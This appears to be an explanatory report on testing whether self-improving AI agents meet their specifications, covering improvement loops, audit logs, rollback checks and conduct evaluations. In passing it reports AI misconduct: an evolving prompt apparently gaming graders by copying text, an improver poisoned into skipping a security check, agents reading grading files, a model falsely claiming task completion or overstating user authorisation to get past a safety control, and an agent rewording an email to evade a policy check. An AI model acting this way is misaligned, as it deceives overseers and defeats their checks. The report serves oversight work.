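# Testing whether a self-improving AI system meets its specification from observed behaviour

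## What is a self-improving system, and what does it mean for one to meet a specification?

A self-improving system is an AI system that uses experience or feedback to make lasting changes to itself that affect its later work. The change can be as small as a new line in a memory file or as large as a new round of training. Most current examples are agents, which are programs in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools, running code and reading the results.

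To count as self-improving, a system must improve in a lasting way. An agent that drafts, criticises and rewrites an answer has improved that answer. Even if someone keeps the revised answer, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does not count this as persistent improvement unless a reusable part of the system also changes. The system must also use what it has stored, as *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

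Researchers disagree about how autonomous a self-improving system must be. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, include only systems that decide for themselves when and what to change, without human approval at each step. Zhou and colleagues allow a person to approve the changes, as do Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. The broader definition suits assessment better, because a change alters the system whether or not a person approved it. Zhou and colleagues also require that the changes make the agent better. An assessor cannot include this requirement in the definition, because whether a change helped may be in dispute.

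### The improvement loop in one example

*Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), a worked example that OpenAI published for developers, shows the whole mechanism on a small scale. It starts with an agent that summarises sections of a drug-manufacturing file, the kind of document that companies submit to regulators. The agent's initial prompt, the instruction that its language model receives with every task, is two short sentences telling it to produce a summary. Four automatic graders score each summary from 0 to 1. The first checks whether the chemical names in the source reappear exactly, the second checks whether the length is close to 100 words, and the third measures how similar the text is to the source. The fourth is another language model with a marking guide. A summary passes if at least three graders pass it or if the average score reaches 0.85. When a summary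 fails, a separate model receives the old prompt, the source section, the failed summary and a reason for the failure, and writes a new prompt. The agent gets up to three attempts at each section.

Pu and colleagues divide loops of this kind into four steps: diagnose a weakness, propose a change, evaluate it, and adopt it. The summariser's diagnosis is crude, as the code just turns each failed grade into a sentence, such as one saying that the summary left out some chemical names. Diagnosis can also go wrong when the test itself is faulty. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, from Carnegie Mellon University, reports an audit of 74 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. The audit found problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks and problems with the agent in only 35. It covered tasks chosen because agents often failed them, so the figures do not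 describe the benchmark as a whole, but an agent learning from those scores would often have been responding to faults in the benchmark rather than its own.

The proposal is the new prompt, and the evaluation is a fresh summary of the same section, which the graders score again. Adoption is when the change becomes part of the system, and it can happen before evaluation. The summariser starts using each new prompt before the graders score it. If all three attempts at a section fail, it starts the next section with a prompt that no grader has scored, though this never happened in the published run. In other systems, a person controls adoption. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* describes a developer approving each change at first, with more automation as trust in the tests grows.

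Zhou and colleagues write the proposal step as

Ãₜ₊₁ = U(Aₜ, τₜ, fₜ)

where Aₜ is the agent after t rounds of change, τₜ is the record of what it did, fₜ is the feedback, and U is the procedure that turns these into a candidate, Ãₜ₊₁. If the candidate wins acceptance it becomes the next agent, Aₜ₊₁; otherwise the agent stays as it was. The improver is the part of the system, or the procedure, that proposes changes and decides which to keep, so it takes in both U and the rule for acceptance. A successor is a later version of the system that inherits earlier changes.

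### What can change

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides the parts of an agent that can change into model, context, tools and architecture. Liu and colleagues add the agent's environment and the improver itself. For an assessor, it is more useful to classify changes by how far their effects reach.

| Part | Example of a self-made change | What the change can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent stores how it repaired a fault and looks this up later | Tasks in which it retrieves the entry |
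| Prompts and skills (files of instructions for one kind of task) | The summariser's new prompt | Every task that loads the instructions |
| Tools | The agent writes a small utility and keeps it | Tasks that call the utility |
| Code around the model (the harness) | A new rule for when to retry, check or stop | Nearly every task |
| Weights (the numbers that training sets inside the model) | Further training on the agent's own attempts | Potentially all behaviour |
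| Improver | A new method for choosing which changes to try | All later changes |
| Evaluator (whatever scores the candidates) | New pass criteria | Which changes survive, and what a score means |

Changes to memory and skills are already common in commercial software. Zhou and colleagues list fourteen coding products that, as of September 2026, had a documented way to keep changes they make to themselves. Eleven change only memory, skills and similar material, and three change the harness. None is documented as making lasting changes to its model's weights based on a user's code.

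Warp, a company that makes software for developers, uses such loops to manage its own open-source repository. In *How to build a self-improvement loop for your Skills*, Lloyd describes an agent that labels each incoming report as ready to implement, as a duplicate or as lacking information. A person who disagrees with a label changes it and writes down why. Once a day, another agent reads these corrections and edits the skill file the labelling agent works from. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude*, from August 2026, presents the pattern as one anyone can use.

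### Fixed and changing improvers

In the summariser, only the prompt improves. The graders and the instructions to the model that writes new prompts stay the same. Other systems also revise the improver. Pu and colleagues explain the difference using three versions of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches.

The simplest version of a self-improving system adds an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests before submitting. This changes its later work but not how it learns. Another version leaves the prompt alone and changes the rule that selects examples for its next round of training, so that more of them show a missed test and its correction. This changes part of the mechanism that improves it. The last version changes how it revises such selection rules. It used to adjust the rule directly from a count of failures, but now it searches over several candidate rules and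 compares the results. Only this version is recursive self-improvement by Pu and colleagues' definition, because the mechanism that governs future learning has changed and will be used again. They write the update procedure as Uₜ, and one of its outputs is its replacement, Uₜ₊₁.

Liu and colleagues stress that better performance by a system does not show that its improver has got better. A fixed procedure can go on producing better agents for some time. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, concludes that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make later ones. The work Wen reviewed did not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement. An assessor still needs to examine the improver, because a revised improver can be worse than the old one or can drop a check that a requirement depends on.

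### Specifications, requirements and assessors

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the vocabulary of checking things against requirements, grew out of a short list of terms for certifying manufactured goods. It defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", and conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object fulfils such requirements, though the result can be negative. It does not define "conformity" itself, so this report needs a working definition.

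A specification is the written set of requirements that an assessor checks the system against. It may be a contract, a regulation or a technical standard, and a draft specification written specifically for self-evolving systems appeared in 2026. A system conforms if it satisfies every requirement that applies to it within a stated scope, which might name a version, a type of task and a period of use. ISO/IEC notes that the requirements for an audit are set before the audit so that the auditor can collect the relevant information. Another reason to set them first for a self-improving system is that an improver that can edit the requirements can make the system conform by changing them.

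The assessor is the person or body that judges whether the system meets its specification, and does not build or run the system. ISO/IEC distinguishes assessment by the provider (first party), by someone with a user's interest in what is being assessed, such as a regulator acting for consumers (second party), and by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest (third party). A consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control counts as first party, and so is not an assessor as defined here.

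A verdict records one requirement as met, violated or inconclusive. Suppose a drug company wrote three requirements for the summariser, and an assessor had only the five-section log that Kwatra and colleagues published.

The first requirement is that the agent makes at most three attempts at any section. The log lists every attempt, and no section has more than three, so the verdict for that run is "met".

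Suppose next that every summary the agent delivers must pass all four graders. The graders' stated thresholds are 0.8 for chemical names and 0.85 for each of the others, so a summary that passed all four would average at least 0.8375. The loop recorded a pass on the last section, but the average was 0.750, so the summary must have failed at least one grader and violated the requirement.

The company might also require the system to keep, with each prompt, a record of the evaluation that led to it. The code has fields for this record, but the basic loop never fills them in. The fields are a configured capability, meaning a function that is installed, switched on or documented, whether or not anyone has seen it work. The log does not show the stored records, so the verdict from the log alone is inconclusive. The result is a gap, meaning a requirement, or part of one, that the evidence does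 not settle, together with the reason.

In such a case, the assessor wants observed operation, which is what the system did, as shown by its effects, event records and responses to tests. The most useful form is often a trace, the time-ordered record of a system's inputs, actions and effects over a period. The published log is a sparse trace that contains scores and version numbers but no summaries.

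### Conformance, capability and safety

Capability is how well a system performs. It comes in degrees, and a claim that it has risen needs a comparison. The summariser's log doesn't provide a suitable one, because version 0 of the prompt averaged 0.805 on the only section it handled, while version 5 averaged 0.802 over three other sections, which may have been easier or harder. Zhou and colleagues say that the changed agent and a frozen copy should attempt the same tasks, under the same conditions, on held-out tests, meaning tests that played no part in choosing or tuning the version being tested. The summariser's tests are not held out, since the model that writes each new prompt has just read the section on which the graders will score that prompt.

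Conformance does not depend on such a comparison unless the specification requires improvement. A mediocre system can fully satisfy a modest specification, and a system whose average score is rising can still break a requirement that the average does not measure, such as a limit on which files it may open.

Conformance also does not guarantee safety or usefulness, because the specification may be poor. By version 5, the summariser's prompt contained the order "Do NOT paraphrase, summarize, interpret" and told the agent to reproduce the source's content and structure exactly. Three of the four graders reward closeness to the source, and passing three is enough. A word-for-word copy of a section longer than 220 words would get full or nearly full marks from those three and zero for length, for a total of about 3 out of 4. The total on the last section was 3.000. Copying is a likely explanation,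 but the log does not break the total down by grader, so it cannot confirm this. If the company had adopted the graders and their pass rule as its specification, an agent that copied everything would conform to it.

Testing whether a system meets its requirements does not show whether they are the right requirements. If someone forgot to write one, even a faultless finding of conformance would not reveal the omission. Such an omission is a nuisance in a summariser, but it could do real harm in an agent that handles payments or patient records.

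### Two difficulties

An assessor sees only part of a system's behaviour. The published run produced ten summaries, from five of the roughly seventy sections in the dataset. A passing test checks only selected behaviour, as Zhou and colleagues put it, but a requirement such as "never omits a chemical name" applies to every section that anyone might submit. Different rules can also produce the same observed behaviour. Kwatra and colleagues write that the loop ends by restoring the prompt with the highest cumulative score, but their code restores the most recent prompt that passed. Both rules select version 5 in the published run, so nobody could tell which one was operating by watching it.

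The system being assessed also keeps changing. Those ten summaries came from six versions of the prompt, and only three came from version 5, the one left in service. An assessor can judge version 5 on those three alone, or can also count summaries from earlier versions as evidence about it, but must then justify doing so. Observing the system for longer provides more evidence but also gives the system more time to change. Pu and colleagues warn that earlier verification may no longer hold when the improver changes.

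Faults, however, can persist from one version to the next. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which poisoned benchmark tasks led an improver to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless, held-out tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. To find out which versions such a fault affects, an assessor needs version binding, a record linking each piece of evidence to the exact versions of the system, specification and test that produced it.

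## What observations would settle each requirement?

Most requirements state a rule, such as "every change must pass a test before it goes live", but not how to check whether the system follows it. Before reading any records, an assessor has to work out what should happen if the system follows the rule, where that would leave a trace, and what observation would show that the system had broken it.

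The May 2026 draft specification for self-evolving systems suits this exercise because its rules about self-made changes are detailed enough to test. It has no official standing, since an agent runtime (software that runs AI agents) wrote it and no standards body has adopted it. The text may also change, so an assessor should record which revision they used.

### What the draft requires

A system can conform to the draft at three levels. At level 1, it detects its own faults and missing functions and writes a structured change proposal for each. At level 2, it may also change its own prompts without approval if the new prompt passes a set of behavioural tests. At level 3, human control increases with the risk of the change. The system can still change prompts on its own, but a change of tool or model must be reviewed as well as pass the tests, and a new agent or a change to the safety controls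 needs a person's approval. Every level also requires conformance to two companion specifications, so testing against this draft alone does not establish full conformance.

An assessor carries out six audits. The detection audit checks whether the system finds the kinds of problem that the draft names, and the proposals audit checks whether its proposals carry an expiry time and a rollback plan. The test gate audit checks whether a failed test blocks a change, and the autonomy audit checks whether each class of risk gets the control it requires. The rollback audit examines what became of the last ten changes, and the state history audit checks whether the last ten proposals moved only through permitted states. The audits do not quite match the levels, since the detection audit covers opportunities for improvement, which a level 1 system need not look for. The assessor therefore has to interpret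 each question according to the level that the operator claims.

The state history is the easiest part to check mechanically, because each proposal is always in one of ten states and the draft permits only certain moves between them.

| State | Meaning | Permitted next states |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The improver has written the proposal | Evaluating, expired |
| Evaluating | The tests are running | Approved, rejected, expired |
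| Approved | The change has passed, and any required reviewer has agreed | Deploying, rejected, expired |
| Deploying | The system is applying the change | Deployed, rolling back, expired |
| Deployed | The change is live and under observation | Degraded, rolling back, expired |
| Degraded | Accuracy has fallen too far, or errors have risen too far | Rolling back, expired |
| Rolling back | The system is restoring the previous version | Rolled back, deployed, expired |
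| Rejected | The change failed its tests, or a reviewer refused it | None |
| Expired | The proposal's time limit ran out | None |
| Rolled back | The previous version is in service again | None |

A log entry that moves a proposal from "rejected" to "deploying" is a violation, whatever reason the system gives. An assessor cannot tell from the state "deployed" alone which version is answering users. That state normally means that the change is live, but the draft also lets a proposal return to it when a rollback fails and the previous version is still in service.

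A formal proof of conformance must cite particular proposals, test results, rollback records, state histories and queries to the decision ledger, the log in which the system records its decisions. Design documents describing the intended architecture do not count as proof, but all the required evidence can still come from the system's own log.

### Three requirements as checks

The draft requires that every change passes a test gate and can be rolled back, and that someone other than the improver starts the rollback. The assessor can check each requirement after writing down four things.

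| Requirement | Trigger | Expected effect | Record needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change passes a test gate | The improver puts forward a new version | The version serves users only after a pass | Test results for that exact version, times of test and release, and a separate log of the versions in service | One version in service without an earlier pass |
| Every change can be rolled back | An order to restore the previous version | The previous version handles new requests | The rollback plan, start and finish times, and the version in service before and after | One change that the system cannot reverse |
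| Someone other than the improver starts the rollback | A fault in a live change | Rollback begins without any action by the improver | The identity behind the order, taken from whatever controls access | One rollback that the improver ordered |

The requirement that every change pass the test gate is hard to confirm from the ledger, which lists only the changes that the system recorded. The assessor needs a second list from another source, such as the log of the company that hosts the language model. If the ledger lists 38 new prompts that went live, the host's log should contain 39 different prompts, counting the original. If it contains 40, at least one prompt reached users outside the recorded process.

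A gate that never blocks anything would also produce a long history of passes. To rule this out, the assessor can submit a change that ought to fail, such as a prompt that tells the agent to leave out a required warning, and check whether it goes live. Even a working gate depends on the quality of its tests, and under the draft the improver names those tests in its own proposal.

A rollback requirement concerns what the system can do, so ordinary operation may never test it. The draft's rollback audit checks whether the system reversed any of its last ten changes and how long that took. If it reversed none, the assessor has learned nothing about whether rollback works and needs a drill. Each kind of change needs its own drill because the expected effect differs. Rolling back a prompt should send traffic back to the old version within seconds. Rolling back a tool should let calls in progress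 finish on the new version and send later calls to the old one. Rolling back a new agent should switch it off but leave its tools available to other agents. Rollback does not recall an email that the faulty version has already sent, so a specification meant to cover such consequences needs a separate requirement for them.

The draft states the rule about who starts a rollback in a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the system must not depend on the improver to begin a rollback. An assessor can test this by switching the improver off, introducing a fault and checking whether a rollback begins. In the strong form, only the monitoring system or an authorised person may begin the rollback of a live change, so the assessor has to know who gave each order. The records the draft requires are not enough for this, because the ledger must name whoever triggers a rollback by hand but need only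 give the reason for an automatic rollback after a fall in accuracy.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can decide from those records whether the system complied, however many events they hold. An assessor therefore cannot determine from a ledger with only the minimum fields whether automatic rollbacks complied with the strong rule. The assessor can discover this on the first day by comparing each requirement with the list of fields, and can ask the operator to add the missing field before the observation period starts.

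The checks also need testing. *Agent Accountability* (Mih, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, recommends running them on a fixed set of sample records with known answers. Some records are valid, some are invalid, and some are so defective that a checker should not give a result. Two teams independently wrote checkers for the same kind of record, and the checkers gave the same result on only a minority of the shared samples, partly because of an assumption that neither team had written down. For the test gate, one useful sample would be a ledger that records the pass a minute after the release.

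### Two defects in the draft

Writing out the checks exposes a fault in the table of states. The only final states are "rejected", "expired" and "rolled back", so there is no final state for a change that works. Under the draft, every proposal also has a time limit that applies in all non-final states.

Suppose a new prompt has a time limit of 30 days. It goes live on day 2, gets through the week of closer monitoring that the draft suggests, and performs well. When the limit runs out on day 30, the proposal is still in the "deployed" state, so the system must attempt a rollback and mark the proposal as expired. The system therefore can't keep a successful change past its time limit without violating the draft.

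This is probably an oversight. Elsewhere, the draft describes the limit as applying to proposals that nobody acts on, and calls a change "stable" once it has survived the observation period. But "stable" is not one of the ten states, and under the draft's own rules the table overrides the prose. Adding "stable" as a final state would prevent the system from rolling back a change that went wrong later, because a final state permits no further moves. A better fix would be to stop counting time toward the limit once a change is deployed.

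The other defect concerns the first version of a prompt. The test gate compares a new version with the one in service, but a first version has no predecessor, so the draft requires the gate to record this and proceed. If "proceed" means moving on to the remaining tests, fixed rules and a minimum score can still block a bad prompt, but nothing can block it if "proceed" means releasing the prompt. Either way, the first version's results become the baseline. If it handles 55% of cases correctly, a successor that handles 56% passes the comparison. A specification can avoid this by setting pass marks that do not depend on an earlier version, as the graders in OpenAI's summariser example do.

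Tests derived from a specification may not reveal its faults. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026) describes a voice agent for debt collection whose specification supplied the training data, the limits of the environment and the test criteria. A separate audit found 11 defects connected with the specification, three of which the corresponding test score had not exposed. One defect that did come to light caused the agent, in about 1% of generated conversations, to disclose a debt to a caller whose identity it had not verified, which Thai law prohibits. An assessor who finds such a defect should report it separately from the verdict and state which reading of the specification the verdict is based on.

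### Which evidence is stronger?

Evidence of a rollback could be a change in the answers users receive, an entry in the ledger, or a statement from the agent that it has restored the old version. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from most to least convincing.

| Evidence | Example for a rollback | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Effects in the world | Users get the previous version's answers again | Something else may have caused the effect |
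| Independently captured events | A traffic router's log shows the switch | The recorder may not cover every route |
| Responses to deliberate tests | The assessor breaks a test copy and the old version returns | Live operation may differ from the test |
| The system's own logs | The ledger contains a rollback entry | The system can omit or invent entries |
| The system's statements | The agent reports that it rolled back the change | There may be no event behind the words |

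In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) show that a record from outside the agent can capture actions missing from the agent's own log. Their tool runs an agent in an isolated environment and records, at the operating-system level, every program it starts, every file it opens and every network address it contacts. An agent's own log usually records only the command. If the agent runs a script that reads private keys and uploads them, its log may contain only a single line naming the script.

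In one study, a coding agent attempted 77 tasks using three language models, with three runs of each task. Even when all three runs passed the tests of the finished work, the agent had sometimes behaved in ways that an assessor looking only at the results would have missed. It had done things unrelated to the task in 18% of these cases, read the files used for grading in 7%, and ignored the developers' guidance in 17%.

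Protecting a log against later editing does not ensure that its entries are true or that nothing is missing. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so that altering one entry breaks the links that follow. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's surrounding software kept about itself. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

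A language model's own statements come last because it can produce a plausible report without having done the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than its predecessors, though some false claims remain. Anthropic's internal monitoring also caught rare cases in which the model got round a safety control, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. An assessor can use a statement like "the user approved this" to decide where to look, but needs a separate record to confirm the approval.

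The ranking applies to evidence about the same event in the same version. A router's log from last month is weaker than a test of the current version if the system has since replaced its rollback code. Some events leave no visible effect. If an agent reads a forbidden file and does nothing with it, a record from the operating system is the best evidence available. Bühler and colleagues distinguish prohibitions from obligations. A single recorded action can prove that an agent broke a prohibition as soon as it happens, but the agent can still meet an obligation, such as consulting the supplied guidance, until the run ends.

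### What records can settle

Nian and colleagues list five things an agent's records must show: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Context is easy to overlook. For example, a log may show an email as an ordinary success even though a policy check blocked an earlier draft and the agent reworded it until it got through. They grade the protection of records on four levels, rising from no protection to logs that only accept additions, logs with a hash chain, and logs with digital signatures that an outsider can verify.

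Keeping good records need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues built and tested a tool that checks each action before it happens and writes a signed record, and found a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. They have not yet done a complete audit of a working system with the whole framework.

Zhao extends this work from single actions to general claims, such as "a person approves every external email". A claim is auditable if someone has specified four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that the assessor can obtain and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a decision. "Our agent is safe" does not meet this definition, whatever the logs contain. Zhao applies the definition to six claims that operators often make.

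| Claim | Minimum evidence | What stays undecided |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Identifiers for the model, tool definitions and controls in the run record match the versions in force | Whether documentation of the model covers the system's controls |
| Every external action is logged | The log matches, in both directions, an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
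| A person approves every external transmission | A permission that a user approved covers each transmission and its details, and was valid at the time | What the person understood, and who is legally responsible |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy text and version in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
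| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and hash chain match keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, and an independent record confirms completeness | Whether the log is truly tamper-proof, and events that no second record covers |
| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | The exact version evaluated, results for each data source against a trivial baseline, and a repeatable run | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

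The claim about documentation is harder to support for a self-improving system, because the documents are out of date as soon as the system adopts a change. The identifiers have to match for each version, not only at launch.

The claim about evaluation includes a trivial baseline because, without one, a score can look better than it is. Zhao tested a set of rules for spotting agents with more permissions than their tasks require. Across all the data, the rules scored 0.654 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. Flagging every agent scored 0.601, and it did slightly better than the rules on two of the six data sources.

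Zhao also proves that some verdicts are impossible without independent records. The proof assumes that the operator's side may leave actions out of its log, and that an outside recorder, such as a mail gateway, accurately reports what passes through it. Any history in which the agent followed the policy throughout has a counterpart with one added forbidden action that the agent did not log. The agent's log is identical in both histories, so any method that reads only this log must give both the same verdict. A verdict of "supported" would be wrong for the history with the forbidden action.

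For the draft specification's test gate, this means the system's own ledger can reveal a violation but can never establish that every change passed. The assessor needs a record that would have shown an untested change, such as the host's log of prompts. The proof shows that such a record is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. If the system can reach users by a route the host does not log, it remains uncertain whether every change passed. Zhao has not yet tested the method on real cases with known violations.

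### Missing records

A missing record can mean that nothing happened or that something happened and nobody recorded it. Zhao illustrates the difference with an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve every email with an attachment before the firm's agent sends it to anyone outside.

Suppose the policy requires a server to issue a permission for each email the agent sends. For one email, the mail gateway shows a delivery, and the agent's chat window recorded that a user clicked to confirm. The server's log for the period is complete and contains no permission for this email, which proves a violation. For another email, the agent's entry doesn't refer to any permission, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its data. A permission may have existed, so the available records can't settle whether the agent broke the policy. The lost log is a separate finding,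 but it would be a mistake to report a violation.

A ledger that shows no faults for three months cannot count in the system's favour either, because the system may have run well or its fault detector may have stopped. The draft therefore requires null records. Each detection run that finds nothing must still write an entry giving the time, the kind of problem it looked for, the period it covered and a count of zero. With weekly runs, a 13-week quarter should produce 13 entries for each kind of problem. If there are only 11, the assessor knows that two weeks are unaccounted for. For other activities, Nian and colleagues similarly suggest explicit markers when a phase of work begins and ends.

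A "no findings" entry comes from the system's own log, and a broken detector could produce one every week. An assessor can test the detector by planting a known fault and checking whether the next entry reports it.

### Requirements about conduct

Checking a requirement such as "be honest about uncertainty" means reading what the system wrote and judging it, because time stamps and permissions cannot settle the question. In most large evaluations, another language model does this.

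Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes software that turns a conduct rule into tests. The software expands the written rule into definitions and borderline cases, then into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours that a policy expert can correct. It generates test cases for conditions the developer chooses, runs the agent on them, and records its tool calls and answers. A model scores each run and cites the rule and the action behind the score. In Microsoft's own checks, model judges typically agreed with human reviewers in 80–90% of cases, while the reviewers agreed with one another in about 90%. Microsoft warns against treating such an evaluation as a compliance certification.

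Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *SpecEval*, which they describe as the first systematic audit of AI models against their developers' published rules. They took 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and 23 from Google's rules for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot. GPT-4.1 wrote test prompts for each statement, and the researchers kept 20 per statement, 2,360 in total. They gave these prompts to 16 models from six developers, and model judges decided whether each response followed the statement.

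The main result measures whether each developer's model followed that developer's rules, with the same model acting as judge. This is a lenient standard, yet none of the three developers met it fully. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64, where 1 means every response complied. These scores don't show how often the models comply in everyday use, because the researchers selected prompts to draw out a mixture of good and bad responses. Google's score is also hard to compare with the others because Google's rules came from a different system.

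Some low scores reflected the wording of the rules more than the behaviour of the models. Under one OpenAI statement, models had to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and admit their lack of expertise. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency. Ahmed and colleagues regard this as a fault in the statement.

OpenAI has since tested its own models on 225 clauses of the Model Spec, using 596 short conversations (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Each conversation came with a human-checked note on what compliance would mean in that case. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. The prompts describe simple, everyday situations and are not designed to trick the model. There were fewer than three prompts per clause on average, so the results are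 weak evidence about any single requirement.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including the OpenAI and Anthropic specifications and several financial regulations. They kept the 489 that an AI assistant could fulfil or break in a single response or tool call. These made up 68% of the obligations in the two developers' specifications but 25% of those in rules on financial conduct, which mostly bind firms. Much of the rulebook for an agent in a bank may therefore cover the bank's procedures, and the agent's behaviour alone cannot show whether the bank meets those rules.

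They left out some of the remaining obligations because testing them would have required asking for prohibited content. They tested each of the others in four ways, ranging from a direct request to a request under hostile pressure. The failure rate depends greatly on whether one counts tests or rules. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's strictest rules in 36.2% of tests, but it broke 70.7% of those rules at least once. The second figure is the relevant one for a specification that allows no violations. By that measure, two Claude models broke 0% and 9.1% of the strictest rules in Anthropic's constitution.

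GPT-4o is sixteen months older than the version of the Model Spec in this test, so some of its failures may reflect rules that did not exist when OpenAI trained it. Rhodes and Singer therefore tested the newer GPT-5.5 on a smaller set of the same tests. It violated 31.7% of the strictest rules, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to the company's constitution.

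The choice of judge also affects the measured violation rate. When Rhodes and Singer had three models from different companies judge the same sample of responses, GPT-4o's violation rate on OpenAI's strictest rules was 22.5%, 35.0% or 42.5%, depending on the judge. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed. Such a method can therefore support the conclusion that one version follows the rules better than another, but whether a version meets a specified limit of, say, 30% violations could depend on which judge is used. The assessor should choose the judge in advance and have people check a sample of its decisions.

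Sometimes the specification does not determine which behaviour is correct. In 2025, Anthropic gave twelve models from four developers scenarios where two values conflicted, such as social equity and business effectiveness, and found many cases in which the models behaved differently from one another. If a specification names both values without ranking them, an assessor can record which one the system chose, but no observation will show whether that choice conforms.

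## Why is a configured capability not proof that it works?

An operator can truthfully report that a system has a rollback function when the code exists, the setting is on and the manual describes it, even if nobody has seen it restore anything. But successfully removing a faulty change from service depends on further conditions, any of which can fail without a visible sign until a fault occurs.

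### From a setting to a working function

The table follows a rollback function from its first appearance in the software to reliable use.

| Step | Typical failure | Observation that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The manual describes rollback, but the release has no code for it | The code is in the version now running |
| Switched on | A production setting disables the code | The running system's own settings, not the repository's, show it as on |
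| Reachable | The rollback code lacks permission to redirect traffic, or someone has deleted the old version | Using its live permissions, the function fetches the old version and gets a valid reply from the traffic router |
| Triggered | The monitor reads the wrong measurement, so a fault never starts a rollback | A planted fault leads to a rollback order |
| Effective | The order goes out, but one server keeps the faulty version | Users on every route get the old version's answers |
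| Effective over time | Rollback worked in March, but its password expired in May | The test succeeds again at intervals and after relevant changes |

An assessor rarely needs six separate tests. If a planted fault leads to a rollback that restores service, the rollback function must have been present, switched on and reachable. Testing the steps separately is then most useful for finding out why a test failed. But a function can be switched on and never fire, so showing that it is switched on doesn't prove that it works. A test on a copy of the system also can't show that the function is switched on in the live system, because the copy has its own settings.

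*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a scheme for grading released versions of AI agents. The scheme rates 40 capabilities from 0 to 3 and separately records what kind of evidence supports each rating. A mechanism that appears only in the documentation gets half the credit it would get if the assessor had tested it, and one found in the code usually gets 70%. If a framework (ready-made software for building agents) offers a safeguard that the release does not enable, the rating cannot exceed 1.

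The scheme rates agents from 0 to 7 "stripes", and any rating above two requires runs that demonstrate the safety behaviours. Naik and colleagues give the example of an approval step that is in the code but disabled by a setting in production. They applied the scheme to 30 public agents using only code and documentation, so none could get more than two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe, one got two, and the evidence left the other twelve undecided. The two-stripe limit comes from the scheme's rules and is not evidence of how the agents behave. The researchers also assigned the credits by their own judgement, which they have not yet calibrated.

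The last step in the table is easy to neglect, because a function can stop working even if nobody has changed it. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) lists causes such as a model update, an expired permission or a change in the data format of an outside service. It also describes an agent that legal staff at a large aerospace company had built for sensitive work. Nobody knew, when asked, how anyone would notice if the agent stopped working correctly or who would be alerted.

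Levy and Berger propose a "readiness contract", a short list of observable conditions that software checks on a schedule and after relevant changes. For rollback, the list might include that the old version can be retrieved and that the password for the router is valid. When their prototype checker cannot inspect a property, it reports the property as unknown rather than assuming that it holds. The checker gave the expected answer in six scenarios, but Levy and Berger wrote those scenarios themselves, so the result shows that the method is workable but not how many real failures it would catch.

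### A system that measured itself and did nothing

An appendix to the draft specification for self-evolving systems describes a customer relationship management (CRM) system, which a company uses to track its customers and sales. The system measured the accuracy of its own AI features and posted the reports in a chat channel, but no agent read them or proposed a change. In the appendix's example, the reports could show that a feature for scoring potential customers was right only 45% of the time without leading to any change.

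An assessor who checked only the measurements would have found nothing wrong with them. The system had no connection between a poor result and a change, and a list of installed components would not show that this was missing. To test for the connection, the assessor can take each report in which accuracy fell below the operator's threshold and look for a change proposal that cites it. If there are several such reports and no proposal cites any of them, the system has violated a requirement to act on measurements, even if the measurements were accurate.

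The system also had 18 behavioural tests, so its operator could have answered "yes" if asked whether it had any. But the tests ran after a person had released a new version, too late to keep a bad version from users, and they were not connected to changes the system made to itself. The only account of this system comes from the draft, which also derives its rules from the case. The case illustrates the failure well but doesn't show how common it is.

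### Correct figures with misleading labels

Records of real operation can mislead in a similar way when a figure's label doesn't match what it measures. In *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things*, Creadore and Woakz (2026) traced several figures from the Praxa AI agent system to their underlying code and records. They worked from stored records and did not run the live system. Creadore writes from a Praxa address, so the audit is closer to first-party than independent.

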